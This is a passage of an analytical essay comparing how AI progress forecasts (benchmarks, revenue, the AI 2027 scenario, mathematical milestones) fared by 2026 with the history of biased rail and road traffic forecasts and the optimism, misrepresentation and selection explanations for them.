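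On adoption, Todd reports that most panelists expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025. The actual figure was 5.7 percent, which is 43 percent higher. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. However, most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

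### Mathematics, decades early

The widest miss was in mathematics. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. One question is when AI will be able to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The combined answer in 2023 was 27 years, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, and researchers put even theorems good enough for a top journal 22 years away.

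The 2024 round, held in December, surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Todd gives their median forecast as about 2054, slightly later than in the previous year's round. In September 2026 AI seems to have solved the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. The researchers' median forecast implied a wait of about 29 years, but the actual wait was 21 months if the Navier–Stokes solution holds.

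Few other forecasters did well. Todd had put the chance at 7 percent by December 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who predicted it, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". The LEAP experts' forecast looks sensible by comparison, though it had a weaker condition and a later deadline. They gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040.

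This result needs some care, because a date forecast can be shown to be too late long before it can be shown to be too early. For one of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey, wiring a new house, researchers expected AI to need 17 years. If AI learns to do it next year, the forecast will immediately prove too pessimistic, but if AI needs 40 years, nobody will know the forecast was wrong until the 2040s. An early check of date forecasts will therefore mostly find errors of pessimism. The same applies, to a lesser extent, to forecasts for the end of 2026 that actual results had already passed by the summer. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading labs may turn out too high, but it can't count as a miss until the year is over.

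This is a reason not to assume that the researchers' other dates are equally wrong, but it does not make the Millennium forecast any better. A median of 2054 means that the researchers, taken together, saw an even chance that the milestone would take almost three decades or more.

### AI 2027, regraded

Scoring forecasts for a fixed date avoids this problem, and so does scoring a scenario that describes each year in turn. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was moving at 65 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*. It raised that estimate to about 75 percent in a preliminary July update, and Kokotajlo still used 75 percent in the August assessment by Lifland and colleagues.

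Some of the rise from 65 to 75 percent may come from a change in which predictions they graded. For the August assessment, they dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench Verified that had gone badly, and the predictions about computing power for late 2025. They also split one prediction about research speed into two. Such changes are reasonable when old predictions stop being informative, but they make the rise an imperfect measure of acceleration.

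The scenario's individual predictions missed in both directions. It gave the leading company revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's figure at around $65 billion, 71 percent higher. It had the leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication, but OpenAI didn't reach that value until October, so on that measure events moved at about a third of the forecast speed. The worst error in the August assessment was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion, where one survey showed no rise at all. The 2025 survey respondents made the same mistake. The scenario also described China merging its AI companies into a national project, which had not happened.

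By November the forecasters had concluded that they were predicting progress too slow, after finding in February that their predictions were too fast. METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress implied that AI was speeding up AI research by a factor of 1.7. According to Lifland and colleagues, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model had in August put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4 percent.

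### Which forecasters came closest

Todd ranks superforecasters and the general public last. By his account, AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. He judges company leaders only slightly too optimistic, and says someone who had read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

The low rank of superforecasters rests partly on older evidence. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave the four AI results an average probability of 24.6 percent, compared with 9.7 percent from superforecasters. In LEAP the two groups usually agree, and where they differ, the experts tend to predict more progress. But on the time-horizon questions of spring 2026, superforecasters predicted slightly more progress than the experts by the end of the year and expected the 8-hour mark two years earlier. The public's low rank is better supported, because the public was the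 most cautious group on that question too, and in 2022 a sample of educated members of the public did far worse than the typical tournament participant.

The favorable verdict on company leaders depends on which of their predictions one picks. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects what it calls the loudest public predictions. It had settled five by September, and only the one about an Olympiad gold medal had come true. Three of the four failed predictions came from heads of AI companies and had a 2025 deadline: Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code, Elon Musk of xAI that AI would be smarter than any human, and Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce. The fourth, a much older prediction, came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by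 2021.

Five hand-picked predictions are a poor sample, and a collection of high-profile predictions will lean optimistic. The label "missed" also covers both predictions that come true three months late and those that never come true. Todd's rule of thumb and the ledger's list are compatible if most of the leaders' misses were by fairly short periods, but neither source has enough cases to show whether they were.

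A smaller dispute, over when AI would match top human forecasters, is easier to judge. In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver predicted it would take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the institute announced that AI had probably matched skilled humans on its own test. In another contest that summer, ten professionals still beat the best ten AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a difference that Wilson (2026) calls statistically insignificant in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025. Cowen was clearly closer, although four of the ten professionals each did better than every AI forecaster in the summer contest.

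### A few questions that move together

Audits of roads cover more than a thousand projects, while the record of AI forecasts has perhaps a few dozen settled questions. Those questions are also far from independent, because a general speed-up in AI progress raises scores in maths, coding and computer use together. Epoch AI notes that FrontierMath and OSWorld scores closely follow those on the more research-related benchmarks.

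In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave the four AI results probabilities of 9.3, 7.2, 20.1 and 2.3 percent. How poor these forecasts were depends on whether the results were independent. If they were, the chance of all four happening would be about 3 in 100,000, and we would have to conclude that the superforecasters had badly misunderstood AI. If one common cause drove all four, the chance could be as high as 2.3 percent, the smallest of the individual figures. The forecasts would still be poor, but they would have missed one development rather than four. Road audits have a weaker form of the same problem, because the 2008 recession lowered traffic on hundreds of roads at once.

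The period is also short. As of the end of 2025, benchmark forecasts had been about right on average, and a famous scenario had predicted faster progress than had occurred. Todd scored forecasts over the 18 months ending in October 2026 and found that nearly everyone had predicted progress that was too slow. Both findings are correct for their dates, but a slowdown next year could reverse the second. The evidence on revenue is a little stronger, because forecasts for both 2025 and 2026 were too low, though they cover almost the same companies.

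### An audit of the measurements

A forecast can also be hard to score because the measurement changes. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of the benchmark's tasks in July 2025, halfway through the forecast year, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages. For FrontierMath, survey respondents started from OpenAI's own measurement of o3, about 25 percent, but Epoch AI measured the final result. Epoch AI's best score for o3 was 18.7 percent, so the real rise over the year was probably larger than the table above shows.

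*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audits the public data up to 12 August 2026. Costa had set out to forecast AI milestones from the computing power used in training, but found that the data could not support it. Of the 62 AI systems he selected, 43 have a public estimate of training compute and 26 have a METR time horizon, but only seven have both. The gaps are systematic, because METR's measurements in the sample are all of closed systems, and companies increasingly keep the training compute of closed systems secret. None of the closed 2026 systems in the sample has a public compute figure. A trend line through the seven systems with both measurements would mostly reflect which companies published what.

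Costa also found that METR's time-horizon work produced 52 of the 71 measurements in the sample, or 73 percent. He doesn't blame METR for this, and METR's openness about its methods made much of his audit possible. But if its choice of tasks makes progress look faster or slower than it is, there is hardly any other source to correct the error.

His third finding is that a new version of a test can change how fast progress appears to be. METR has published two versions of its time horizon, and Costa compared the seven systems that both versions cover. If the new version had simply multiplied every result by the same factor, the slope between the two on a logarithmic scale would be 1. The slope was 1.21, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.39, so the same progress looks about 20 percent faster on the new version.

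This may have affected published timelines. When the AI Futures Project cut its estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, its stated reasons included the switch to the new version and data from newer models. Dividing 5.5 months by Costa's slope gives 4.6 months, so the switch could account for most of the cut. But the interval is so wide that the switch could explain nearly all of the cut or almost none of it. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10 percent difference would require about 31 systems measured on both versions.

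The audit offers some support for using log-odds. Costa compared six systems on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope was 1.31 in raw percentages and 0.98 in log-odds, so on that second scale the harder test seems to lower every score by about the same amount. Six systems are too few to prove much. The sample of 62 was also his own selection, so his percentages describe only that sample. His criticisms apply more to trend lines than to the scored forecasts above, because a forecast of METR's published number can be right or wrong regardless of how meaningful that number is.

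### Dates that have not arrived

The forecasts people care about most have not yet been resolved. The median LEAP expert gives an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning roughly a system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work. If that happens, the median year is 2050, or 2047 for superforecasters. In November 2026, members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent. The definitions differ a little, but not nearly enough to explain a gap of two decades.

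*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, identifies the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses. It also shows how far the wording of a question can move the answer. In the 2023 survey of researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Different phrasings of the same definition moved the date by another 10 to 15 years. In a similar case, the Forecasting Research Institute revised its first LEAP report after a critic, titotal, showed that it had misread answers to a question about how the panel would later judge events (recorded in readers' comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*).

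Short-range results have so far not shown who the best long-range forecasters are. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on settled questions was almost uncorrelated with people's views on long-term risks. In the survey for 2025, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the research benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected them later. One reason is that people can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about how much those scores matter.

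The only other evidence is forecasters' revisions, which are a poor substitute for outcomes. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks the dates that well-known forecasters have published. The dates moved earlier in 2023 and 2024 and later in 2025. In early 2026, every forecaster who published a change moved to an earlier date. When a forecaster moves a date from 2032 to 2029, at least one of the two dates must be wrong, but nobody can yet say which. The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament closes in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1 percent chance, and experts gave it 9 percent.

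## Why errors lean one way: advocacy and project selection

Rail forecasts up to 1998 were on average about twice actual ridership, and toll-road forecasts were also too high, though by less. Random mistakes should make about as many forecasts too low as too high. Researchers have three main explanations for why forecasts run high. Forecasters may sincerely expect too much of their own plans (optimism bias). They or their clients may slant the numbers on purpose to win approval or money (strategic misrepresentation). Or the forecasts may be fair as a whole, but governments tend to approve the projects whose forecasts happen to be too high, and auditors see only the approved projects (selection bias).

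These explanations don't all apply equally well to AI. The head of an AI company has something to sell, but most people who answer forecasting surveys don't, and AI progress doesn't depend on anyone approving a forecast.

### Honest optimism

In one experiment, psychology students predicted when they would finish their theses. They took 55 days on average, 22 more than predicted, and 70 percent finished late, although the researchers had asked for realistic predictions. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) uses this as an example of the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long their own task will take even when they know that most similar tasks ran late. The paper attributes the fallacy to the inside view, in which people think through the steps of their own project and leave out the delays that other projects have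 had.

Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo also blame anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one encounters. In a classic experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. Those who saw 10 gave a median answer of 25 percent, and those who saw 65 gave 45 percent. The first ridership estimate for a new railway could affect later ones in a similar way, although planners sometimes make large revisions. The Cleveland bus line's planners, for example, cut their early forecast by more than a third.

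In *Survival of the Un-fittest* (2009), Flyvbjerg doubts that optimism bias is a main cause of the errors. He argues that the experiments on this bias mostly involve simple tasks and amateurs, whereas professional forecasters would notice their mistakes and learn from them. The errors in his data did not shrink over 30 years, so he concludes that something other than honest optimism must be keeping them large.

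This argument assumes that forecasters find out how their forecasts turned out. A large project commonly takes 10 to 15 years from the start of planning to opening, and McNally's remark that modellers have little time to check old forecasts suggests that many never find out. A forecaster might see only a few results in a whole career. The lack of improvement is therefore weaker evidence against optimism bias than Flyvbjerg makes it out to be. In his paper with Garbuio and Lovallo, he treats optimism and deception as complementary. The three of them expect the largest errors where forecasters gain from slanting their forecasts and get little feedback, and they place rail projects in this group. Weather forecasters are at the other extreme because they have no reason to lie and learn the next day whether they were right.

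### Deliberate slanting

Martin Wachs, a professor of urban planning in Los Angeles, wrote that American consultants and planners had often "cooked" forecasts to win federal money, and some consultants admitted as much to him in interviews. An article in TR News, the magazine of the US Transportation Research Board, explains that a forecaster can do this without changing the computer model, simply by assuming that downtown employment will jump or that car ownership will grow slowly. Nobody can prove such an assumption false at the time. The article adds that Pickrell's 1990 audit was too generous to forecasters, because it assessed how they would have done if their assumptions had come true, not whether the assumptions were realistic.

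Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi interviewed people who had worked on large British transport projects and heard similar accounts. One planner said that planners often know the budget is too low but find it hard to tell the politicians, who know that high costs reduce the chance of national funding. Another interviewee said, "It's all about passing the test", meaning project approval. Flyvbjerg argues that such a system picks the wrong projects, because the ones with the most inflated forecasts look best on paper and then perform worst.

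Flyvbjerg and colleagues also collected the stated causes of error for 234 projects, more than the 210 in their audit because for some projects they knew the cause of the error but not its size. For rail, the two most common stated causes were uncertainty about trip distribution and "deliberately slanted forecasts". Slanting was a stated main cause for 25 percent of rail projects and for none of the road projects. For roads, the most common stated causes were trip generation and land use that developed differently from the plan.

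The true share could be higher or lower than 25 percent. For some projects, the researchers asked managers to explain the error. For others, they used a mixture of statements by managers and by other researchers, and could not always tell these apart. The figure may therefore partly reflect what researchers suspected rather than what managers admitted. But managers also have good reasons not to admit to slanting, and some slanting may be recorded under technical causes. For example, Flyvbjerg and colleagues say that forecasters often adapt the trip distribution step to fit policies for boosting rail.

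Their other main argument is that rail projects typically compete for discretionary grants from a limited national budget, so a city with a modest forecast may lose the grant to a city with a bold one. Road money usually goes to a highway agency as a block grant, so individual roads compete much less. In *A Desire Named Streetcar* (1992), Pickrell writes that the structure of US federal transit grants gave local officials little incentive to seek accurate information. He expected the bias to last until the government changed the grants.

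### Between a mistake and a lie

Forecasts can be slanted without optimism or deliberate deception if forecasters look for errors mainly when a result is disappointing. Carole Turley Voulgaris, who interviewed 13 US transit professionals, describes this process in *Scaling the Summit*, published in Transfers Magazine. A forecaster whose client wants the project searches the model for errors if it gives a surprisingly low ridership figure, but may accept a surprisingly high one as good news. One forecaster told her that nearly every new run of a model turned up something they had missed, but that when time was short they might not look unless ridership came out low.

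Suppose a third of a model's runs are 20 percent too high, a third are right and a third are 20 percent too low. If the forecaster corrects every low run but keeps the high ones, the final forecasts are almost 7 percent too high on average, even though the model is unbiased and every correction fixed a real error.

*The Ethical Challenges and Professional Responses of Travel Demand Forecasters* draws on interviews with 29 forecasters in the United States and Canada. The forecasters most likely to introduce bias were those who believed their work had little influence on decisions. Some were disillusioned by this and others didn't mind, but both groups made excuses and avoided the ethical questions. This is almost the opposite of Flyvbjerg's explanation that people slant forecasts because forecasts decide who gets the money. Both explanations could apply to the same project if a client slants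 the assumptions and a resigned modeller accepts them.

### How fair forecasts can disappoint

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, showed that approved projects can fall short on average even if nobody lies or is too hopeful. In their model, every proposed project has a true payoff X, which nobody knows until it is built. The forecast Y is the true payoff plus some random noise:

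Y = X + noise

The noise averages zero, so the forecasts are unbiased over all proposals. The government approves a project if Y is above some threshold. (In the full model chance and politics also play a part, and it is enough that a higher forecast makes approval more likely.)

If all proposals have a true payoff of 100 and the government approves only those with forecasts above 110, every approved project will fall short of its forecast. Proposals with forecasts of 80 or 90 would have exceeded theirs, but nobody builds them, so no audit includes them.

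Real proposals differ in quality, so suppose X and the noise are independent and each follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An average proposal then has a payoff of 0. The government receives 461 proposals and approves the 100 with the highest forecasts.

1. The variances of X and the noise add up, so Y has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.414.
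2. The top 100 are the top 21.7 percent. On a bell curve, this group averages 1.354 standard deviations above the mean, so the approved forecasts average 1.354 × 1.414, or about 1.9.
3. X and the noise contribute equally to the spread of Y. On average, half of a forecast's distance from zero is therefore real and half is noise, so the actual payoffs average about 0.96.

The general rule for normal variables with an average of zero is:

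expected payoff = forecast × variance of X / (variance of X + variance of noise)

If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, the multiplier would be 0.8 instead of 0.5, and approved projects would fall short by a fifth instead of a half.

A government that is tired of disappointing projects might demand higher forecasts before it approves anything. This makes the gap larger:

| Proposals approved | Average forecast | Average result |
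|---|---|---|
| All 461 | 0 | 0 |
| Best 230 | 1.13 | 0.57 |
| Best 100 | 1.91 | 0.96 |
| Best 20 | 3.00 | 1.50 |

Proposals that pass a stricter threshold are better on average, but they have also had more luck with the noise. The government gets better projects and bigger disappointments. (In this example, the gap grows in absolute terms but stays at half of the forecast.)

The result depends on each forecast being the true payoff plus noise. Suppose the forecaster knows that half of a proposal's apparent advantage is usually noise, and halves every forecast in advance. The government would still choose the same 100 projects, but their forecasts would average 0.96, which is what they deliver. Eliasson and Fosgerau state their result too broadly, for any forecasts whose errors average zero over all proposals. The halved forecasts meet that condition, yet the chosen projects deliver what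 was forecast on average. Their model probably still describes normal practice, because the four-step method builds a forecast from the details of a region and has no step that adjusts it towards the average.

### Selection in numbers

To see how large the effect could be in practice, Eliasson and Fosgerau took 461 road and rail investments that had competed for a place in Sweden's transport plan for 2010–2021. They treated the estimated benefits and costs as the true ones, added random errors and selected the 100 projects with the highest ratio of benefits to costs. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30 percent, the selected projects' benefits were overestimated, and their costs underestimated, by about 15 percent on average. With a standard deviation of 50 percent, both figures rose to about 30 percent.

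Eliasson and Fosgerau also copied the list until it had 4,610 projects, set the errors at 40 percent and selected only a tenth of the projects. The estimated benefits of the selected projects were then almost 30 percent too high and their estimated costs almost 40 percent too low, and both errors grew rapidly as selection became tougher. The errors were also larger when the projects' true values were more alike, because the ranking then depends more on luck. Even so, the selected projects were much better than randomly chosen ones, so Eliasson and Fosgerau reject Flyvbjerg's description of cost-benefit analysis as "garbage in, garbage out".

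They conclude that selection alone can produce biases of the size seen in practice. But they compare their results with average cost overruns, which ranged from 0 to 50 percent in 21 studies, and errors in rail ridership forecasts are harder to explain this way. They measure an overestimate of benefits against the true value, so when a forecast is 30 percent too high, the actual benefits are about 23 percent below it. This equals the average shortfall on Standard & Poor's toll roads but is less than half the rail shortfall of 51.4 percent. Selection could explain the whole rail error only if the noise were much larger or the competing railways were much more alike.

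Selection also can't explain why Norway's free roads carried 19 percent more traffic than forecast. If the forecasts had been unbiased, choosing among them would have produced a shortfall there too, though a smaller one.

Toll roads often go through a second round of selection, in which companies bid for the right to build and run the road. The company with the highest traffic forecast can offer the best terms, so it tends to win. Economists call this the winner's curse. Suppose five bidders make independent, unbiased forecasts with a standard deviation of 20 percent. The highest forecast will be about 23 percent too high on average, so traffic will be about 19 percent below it. With two bidders, the highest forecast will be only 11 percent too high on average. Bidders who understand the problem can lower their forecasts to compensate. But at BITRE's *Patronage Forecasting Symposium* (2019),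 an Australian workshop, participants noted that the winning consortium, which has the highest forecast, sometimes also assumes the largest catchment area, the area the road draws drivers from.

Honest errors cancel out over all the forecasts made, but not over those that win. Even specialists sometimes overlook this. A World Bank blog post on traffic forecasts says that honest errors should in theory cancel out, because forecasts are as likely to be too high as too low. *Delusion, Distortion, and Curses* (2016), a brief from PPIAF, an advisory programme for private investment in infrastructure, makes the same assumption about error and uncertainty, though it also lists the winner's curse as a separate source of bias.

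### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations lead to different expectations about evidence that is mostly hard to get:

| Evidence | Optimism bias | Misrepresentation | Selection bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts for rejected projects | Too high | Too high | Slightly too low |
| The forecaster's private estimate | Same as published | Lower than published | Same as published |
| Forecasts by someone with no stake in approval | Less inflated | Not inflated | Approved ones still disappoint |
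| Tougher competition for funds | Little change | More inflation | Larger shortfalls |

Nobody can count passengers on an unbuilt railway, so there is no direct evidence about rejected projects. Running the same models on lines that already operate would be a partial substitute. If they predict too many passengers there as well, selection does not fully explain the overestimates.

The last row undermines Flyvbjerg's argument about funding. Competition for discretionary grants gives rail promoters a reason to inflate their forecasts, but it also means that the government rejects more proposals. That selection alone would make rail fall further short of its forecasts than roads do, so the contrast between rail and road fits both explanations.

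Eliasson and Fosgerau suggest a test for selection that needs only finished projects. A weak project needs much more luck than a strong one to get approved, so selection should leave approved weak projects with more inflated forecasts. In the example with 461 proposals, a project is approved if its forecast payoff is above about 1.1. Forecasts for approved projects are too high by an average of 1.6 when the true payoff is 0, but by only 0.3 when it is 2. The promoters of weak projects also have the most reason to cheat, so this pattern would not rule out misrepresentation.

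We can't tell from the improvement in US transit forecasts whether the motive to slant them or the selection effect mattered more. In *What Is a Forecast for?* (2020), Voulgaris reports that forecasters' motives to be accurate may have grown as the forecasts became more transparent, mattered more to local decisions and mattered less to federal funding. *Crystal Balls and Black Boxes*, a study of the same grant programme, reports that the government changed the rules both to make forecasts more accurate and to rely on them less when choosing projects. Relying less on forecasts weakens both the motive to slant them and the selection effect.

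In 2003 the Federal Transit Administration introduced a program called Summit, which calculated the travel time a project would save. It also produced detailed reports on the ridership forecasts, and forecasters discovered serious errors in their own models. One consultant told Voulgaris that earlier practice had been bad "to the point of being almost criminal or fraudulent". At least part of the bias must therefore have been in the forecasts before anyone selected a project. Those errors may not have been innocent, since project sponsors and their forecasters may have had little reason to look for mistakes that favored a project.

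The economist Parra López finds that multilateral development banks such as the World Bank appraise infrastructure projects accurately, with minimal signs of optimism bias, in contrast to earlier findings for national governments. He credits the banks' rules, which separate the people who appraise a project from those who sponsor it and require a review afterwards. These banks also choose among projects, so selection should make their projects disappoint too. Their projects mostly don't disappoint, which is some of the better evidence that motives matter. It isn't conclusive, because the banks may reject fewer proposals at the appraisal stage or finance projects that are easier to forecast.

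### What forecasters think

Næss, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Forecasting inaccuracies*, asked the forecasters themselves. They surveyed people involved in transport planning in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, and report the answers of the 92 who built traffic models or produced forecasts:

| Statement | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| A main source of error is that nobody can predict the future precisely | 53% | 22% |
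| Forecasts often serve to justify projects that politicians have already decided to build | 48% | 32% |
| Forecasters are under pressure to match the visions of clients or superiors | 41% | 32% |
| Rail promoters need optimistic forecasts because cost-benefit analysis undervalues rail | 34% | 20% |
| Deliberate manipulation is a main source of error | 14% | 42% |

Another 22 percent blamed excessive optimism about the project, and 28 percent blamed unrealistic assumptions that clients had specified.

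The low figure for manipulation is hard to interpret. Few people like to accuse their own profession, and Næss and colleagues find it worrying that 13 of the 92 did so anyway. Agreement was much higher for statements that describe slanting without calling it manipulation. A forecaster who enters an implausible growth rate into the model because the client insists on it may sincerely believe that nobody manipulated anything.

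The most popular answer in the survey, that the future is unpredictable, explains the spread of errors better than their bias. Recessions and changes of plan make some forecasts too high and others too low, but they don't leave the average railway with half its forecast ridership. The survey was about inaccuracy in general, so respondents weren't necessarily trying to explain the bias. A fifth of them didn't answer the questions about causes, and some of the other questions covered only whether a practice occurs, not whether it causes errors.

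Næss and colleagues conclude that the explanations complement each other, and this seems right. There is strong evidence that some promoters slant forecasts, but no good estimate of how much of the average error this causes. Project selection must add to the error wherever forecasts influence approval and forecasters don't adjust for the effect. How much it adds is also unknown, partly because studies disagree about how much benefit-cost ratios influence which projects governments choose.

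### AI company leaders

Like rail promoters, the heads of AI companies compete for large sums of other people's money with forecasts of what they are building. In early 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI could surpass "almost all humans at almost everything" shortly after 2027. Anthropic was then negotiating a $2 billion funding round at a $60 billion valuation, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Chief Says AI Could Surpass 'Almost All Humans At Almost Everything'*. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really ‘coming into view’*, described growing hype from company leaders and doubts among academics.

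Benjamin Todd faced the same suspicion that spring, when he published an essay arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay was titled *The case for AGI by 2030*, a reader objected that it opened with the opinions of chief executives. "It's their job to overhype", the reader wrote, comparing them to tobacco executives talking about the safety of tobacco. Todd says that many people accused him of falling for hype. When he scored the forecasts 18 months later, he found that his own had mostly been too slow and that the company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic.

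Whether "slightly" is the right word depends on whether the error is measured in months or as a ratio. Todd's rule of thumb is that what leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months. The middle of that range, 12 months, is twice as long as forecast, a pace ratio of 0.5. That is about as bad as the rail forecasts, which were too high by a factor of two. The error looks small because the forecasts were for the near future, so the delay was only six months. For something predicted in five years, the same ratio would mean a five-year delay, while a six-month delay would hardly matter. The record is too short to show whether the ratio or the number of months is the better guide.

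So the leaders' forecasts do lean in the direction their interests suggest. But many sceptics were wrong to take the leaders' motives as a reason to expect slow progress, because a motive to exaggerate is not evidence of how fast AI is improving. A reader who discounted the leaders' dates by half would have done quite well, while one who ignored them and relied on the typical expert would have expected too little progress.

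Perhaps the leaders stayed fairly close to the truth because they expected people to check. A rail promoter's forecast can't be checked until more than a decade after planning starts, usually under a different mayor. The head of an AI company who predicts something for next year will probably still be in charge then, and may be asking the same investors for more money. It may also have helped that leaders see models before the public does. Nobody has tested either explanation, but if the first is right, it applies much less to forecasts for the 2030s. In the scheme of Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, those forecasts have the same problem as rail forecasts, because the people making them have a reason to exaggerate and feedback is slow.

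Voulgaris advises readers of transit forecasts to be sceptical if they cannot easily find the main inputs and assumptions, if the forecaster's task was to justify a decision already made, or if an unfavourable forecast would take the decision out of the client's hands. These warning signs also work fairly well for AI forecasts. A chief executive's remark in an interview usually shows at least the first. The AI Futures Project publishes its parameters and grades its own predictions, so readers can check its work whatever they think of its motives.

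Optimism bias has similar implications to misrepresentation. It concerns people's own plans, so it could make company leaders expect their products too early, but there is no reason for it to affect academics or superforecasters predicting somebody else's work. Their forecasts should be roughly unbiased, but in fact they predict too little progress.

### Reasons to forecast low

Some people do gain from cautious forecasts. A critic known for calling AI overhyped could lose standing if that proves wrong. A company that wants to avoid new safety rules could understate what its next model will do. Forecasters also face a milder social pressure toward caution, as the reaction to Todd's essay shows. They risk looking gullible as soon as they predict rapid change, but if they wrongly predict slow change, many others will have made the same mistake.

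People can easily invent such motives for any group and get the direction of the bias wrong. One example concerns Ajeya Cotra's report on AI timelines for the funder Open Philanthropy. A reader commenting on the blog Astral Codex Ten had suspected that many such estimates were too early because people hope to live to see AGI. The reader later decided that the bias had gone the other way. Adjusting forecasts for people's supposed motives, the reader added, was easy to justify but "actively misleading". This is one person's experience, but the sceptics of 2025 made a similar mistake.

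Motives also explain the survey results poorly. Any one of the more than 1,000 researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey gained nothing by predicting that AI would solve a famous mathematical problem in the 2050s. Superforecasters built their reputations on accuracy, and members of the public mostly have no position to defend. All three groups expected less progress than occurred, and it would be odd if they all had the same reason to slant their answers.

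### Selection without approval

The Eliasson and Fosgerau model applies only when someone picks projects by their forecasts. Nobody does this for a question such as next year's best score on a maths benchmark. The score becomes known whether forecasters said 30 percent or 90, so an auditor can compare it with every answer in the survey. Project selection therefore can't explain why forecasting panels guess too high or too low. Railway forecasts can't be checked as completely, because rejected projects are never built.

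The model does apply to investors. Suppose 461 founders of AI companies make honest but noisy forecasts of their revenue, and investors fund the 100 who forecast the most. The funded companies will fall short on average, like the approved railways. The same will happen inside a large firm that ranks proposed AI projects by forecast savings and funds the top few. A manager who sees most of them disappoint might wrongly conclude that AI doesn't work or that the staff lied.

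Looking back at successful companies can create the opposite impression, that forecasts were too low. Suppose we take the 461 proposals whose forecasts the forecaster has already halved, and choose the 100 with the best results instead of the best forecasts. Their results average 1.35, but their forecasts average only 0.68. Old forecasts for the AI companies that did best will likewise look too low, even if forecasts for the whole industry were fair. The revenue question in the 2025 survey avoids this problem because AI Digest named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI before the year began. Forecasts for these companies were still much too low, but the three were already leaders, so they can't represent all AI companies.

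Journalists and readers also select forecasts by deciding which ones to repeat. Suppose 20 people estimate the year in which AI will pass some test, with independent errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of three years. On average, the earliest date will be about five and a half years too early and the latest about five and a half years too late. A reporter who wants to contrast believers with sceptics will quote these two, and both will probably be badly wrong even though the group as a whole had no bias.

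The many misses in AI Forecast Ledger may partly reflect this kind of selection, since the site logs only the "loudest" predictions. A fairer test would use all the predictions the same people made.

The choice of benchmarks could bias the record in either direction. Researchers want tests that current models fail. If they write 20 equally hard sets of problems and keep the one on which today's models score lowest, the next models will probably score higher on it even if they are no better, because part of the low score was bad luck. A forecaster who takes the low score at face value will then predict too low a score for the next models. On the other hand, a survey organiser may pick benchmarks that are in the news because scores have just jumped. An unusually fast year is likely to be followed by a slower one, so a forecaster who extrapolates from the jump will probably predict too high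 a score.

The 2025 survey that Epoch AI discusses shows no clear sign of either effect, because its benchmark forecasts missed in both directions. The large misses came later, on FrontierMath in 2026 and on open mathematical problems. Those problems were famous long before anyone asked an AI to solve them, so a lucky choice of test can't explain the miss on them. More likely, such different groups all expected too little progress because they started from the same past trends.

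## Old trends and assumptions carried into new forecasts

Anyone who forecasts traffic or AI progress has to decide which past years to extrapolate from. Some forecasters keep using an old trend after it has ended, and others mistake a short interruption for a new trend. Danish road planners seem to have done both within about ten years.

### Denmark after the oil crises

The oil crises of 1973 and 1979 raised petrol prices while real wages in Denmark were falling, and road traffic declined for the first time in decades. Forecasters recalibrated their models to data from these years because they thought the change would last. In the 1980s the effects of the crises faded and traffic boomed. Over about ten years the error in Danish road forecasts rose from 3 to 55 percent. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no such rise in other countries.

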